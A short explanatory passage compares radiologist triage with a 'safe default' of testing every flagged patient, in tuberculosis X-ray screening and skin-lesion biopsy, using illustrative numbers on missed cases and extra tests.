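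A hospital can also choose a safe default, an action that limits harm whatever the diagnosis. In tuberculosis screening, it could send everyone with a flagged X-ray straight for the Xpert test. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients have the disease and radiologists do as well on them as they did overall in Dhaka. The radiologists would send about 48 patients for the test and miss 2 with tuberculosis. Testing all 100 would avoid those 2 misses and save the radiologists' time, but would require about 52 more tests. For a skin lesion, the equivalent might be a biopsy for every flagged patient, which is harder to justify when most of the lesions are harmless.
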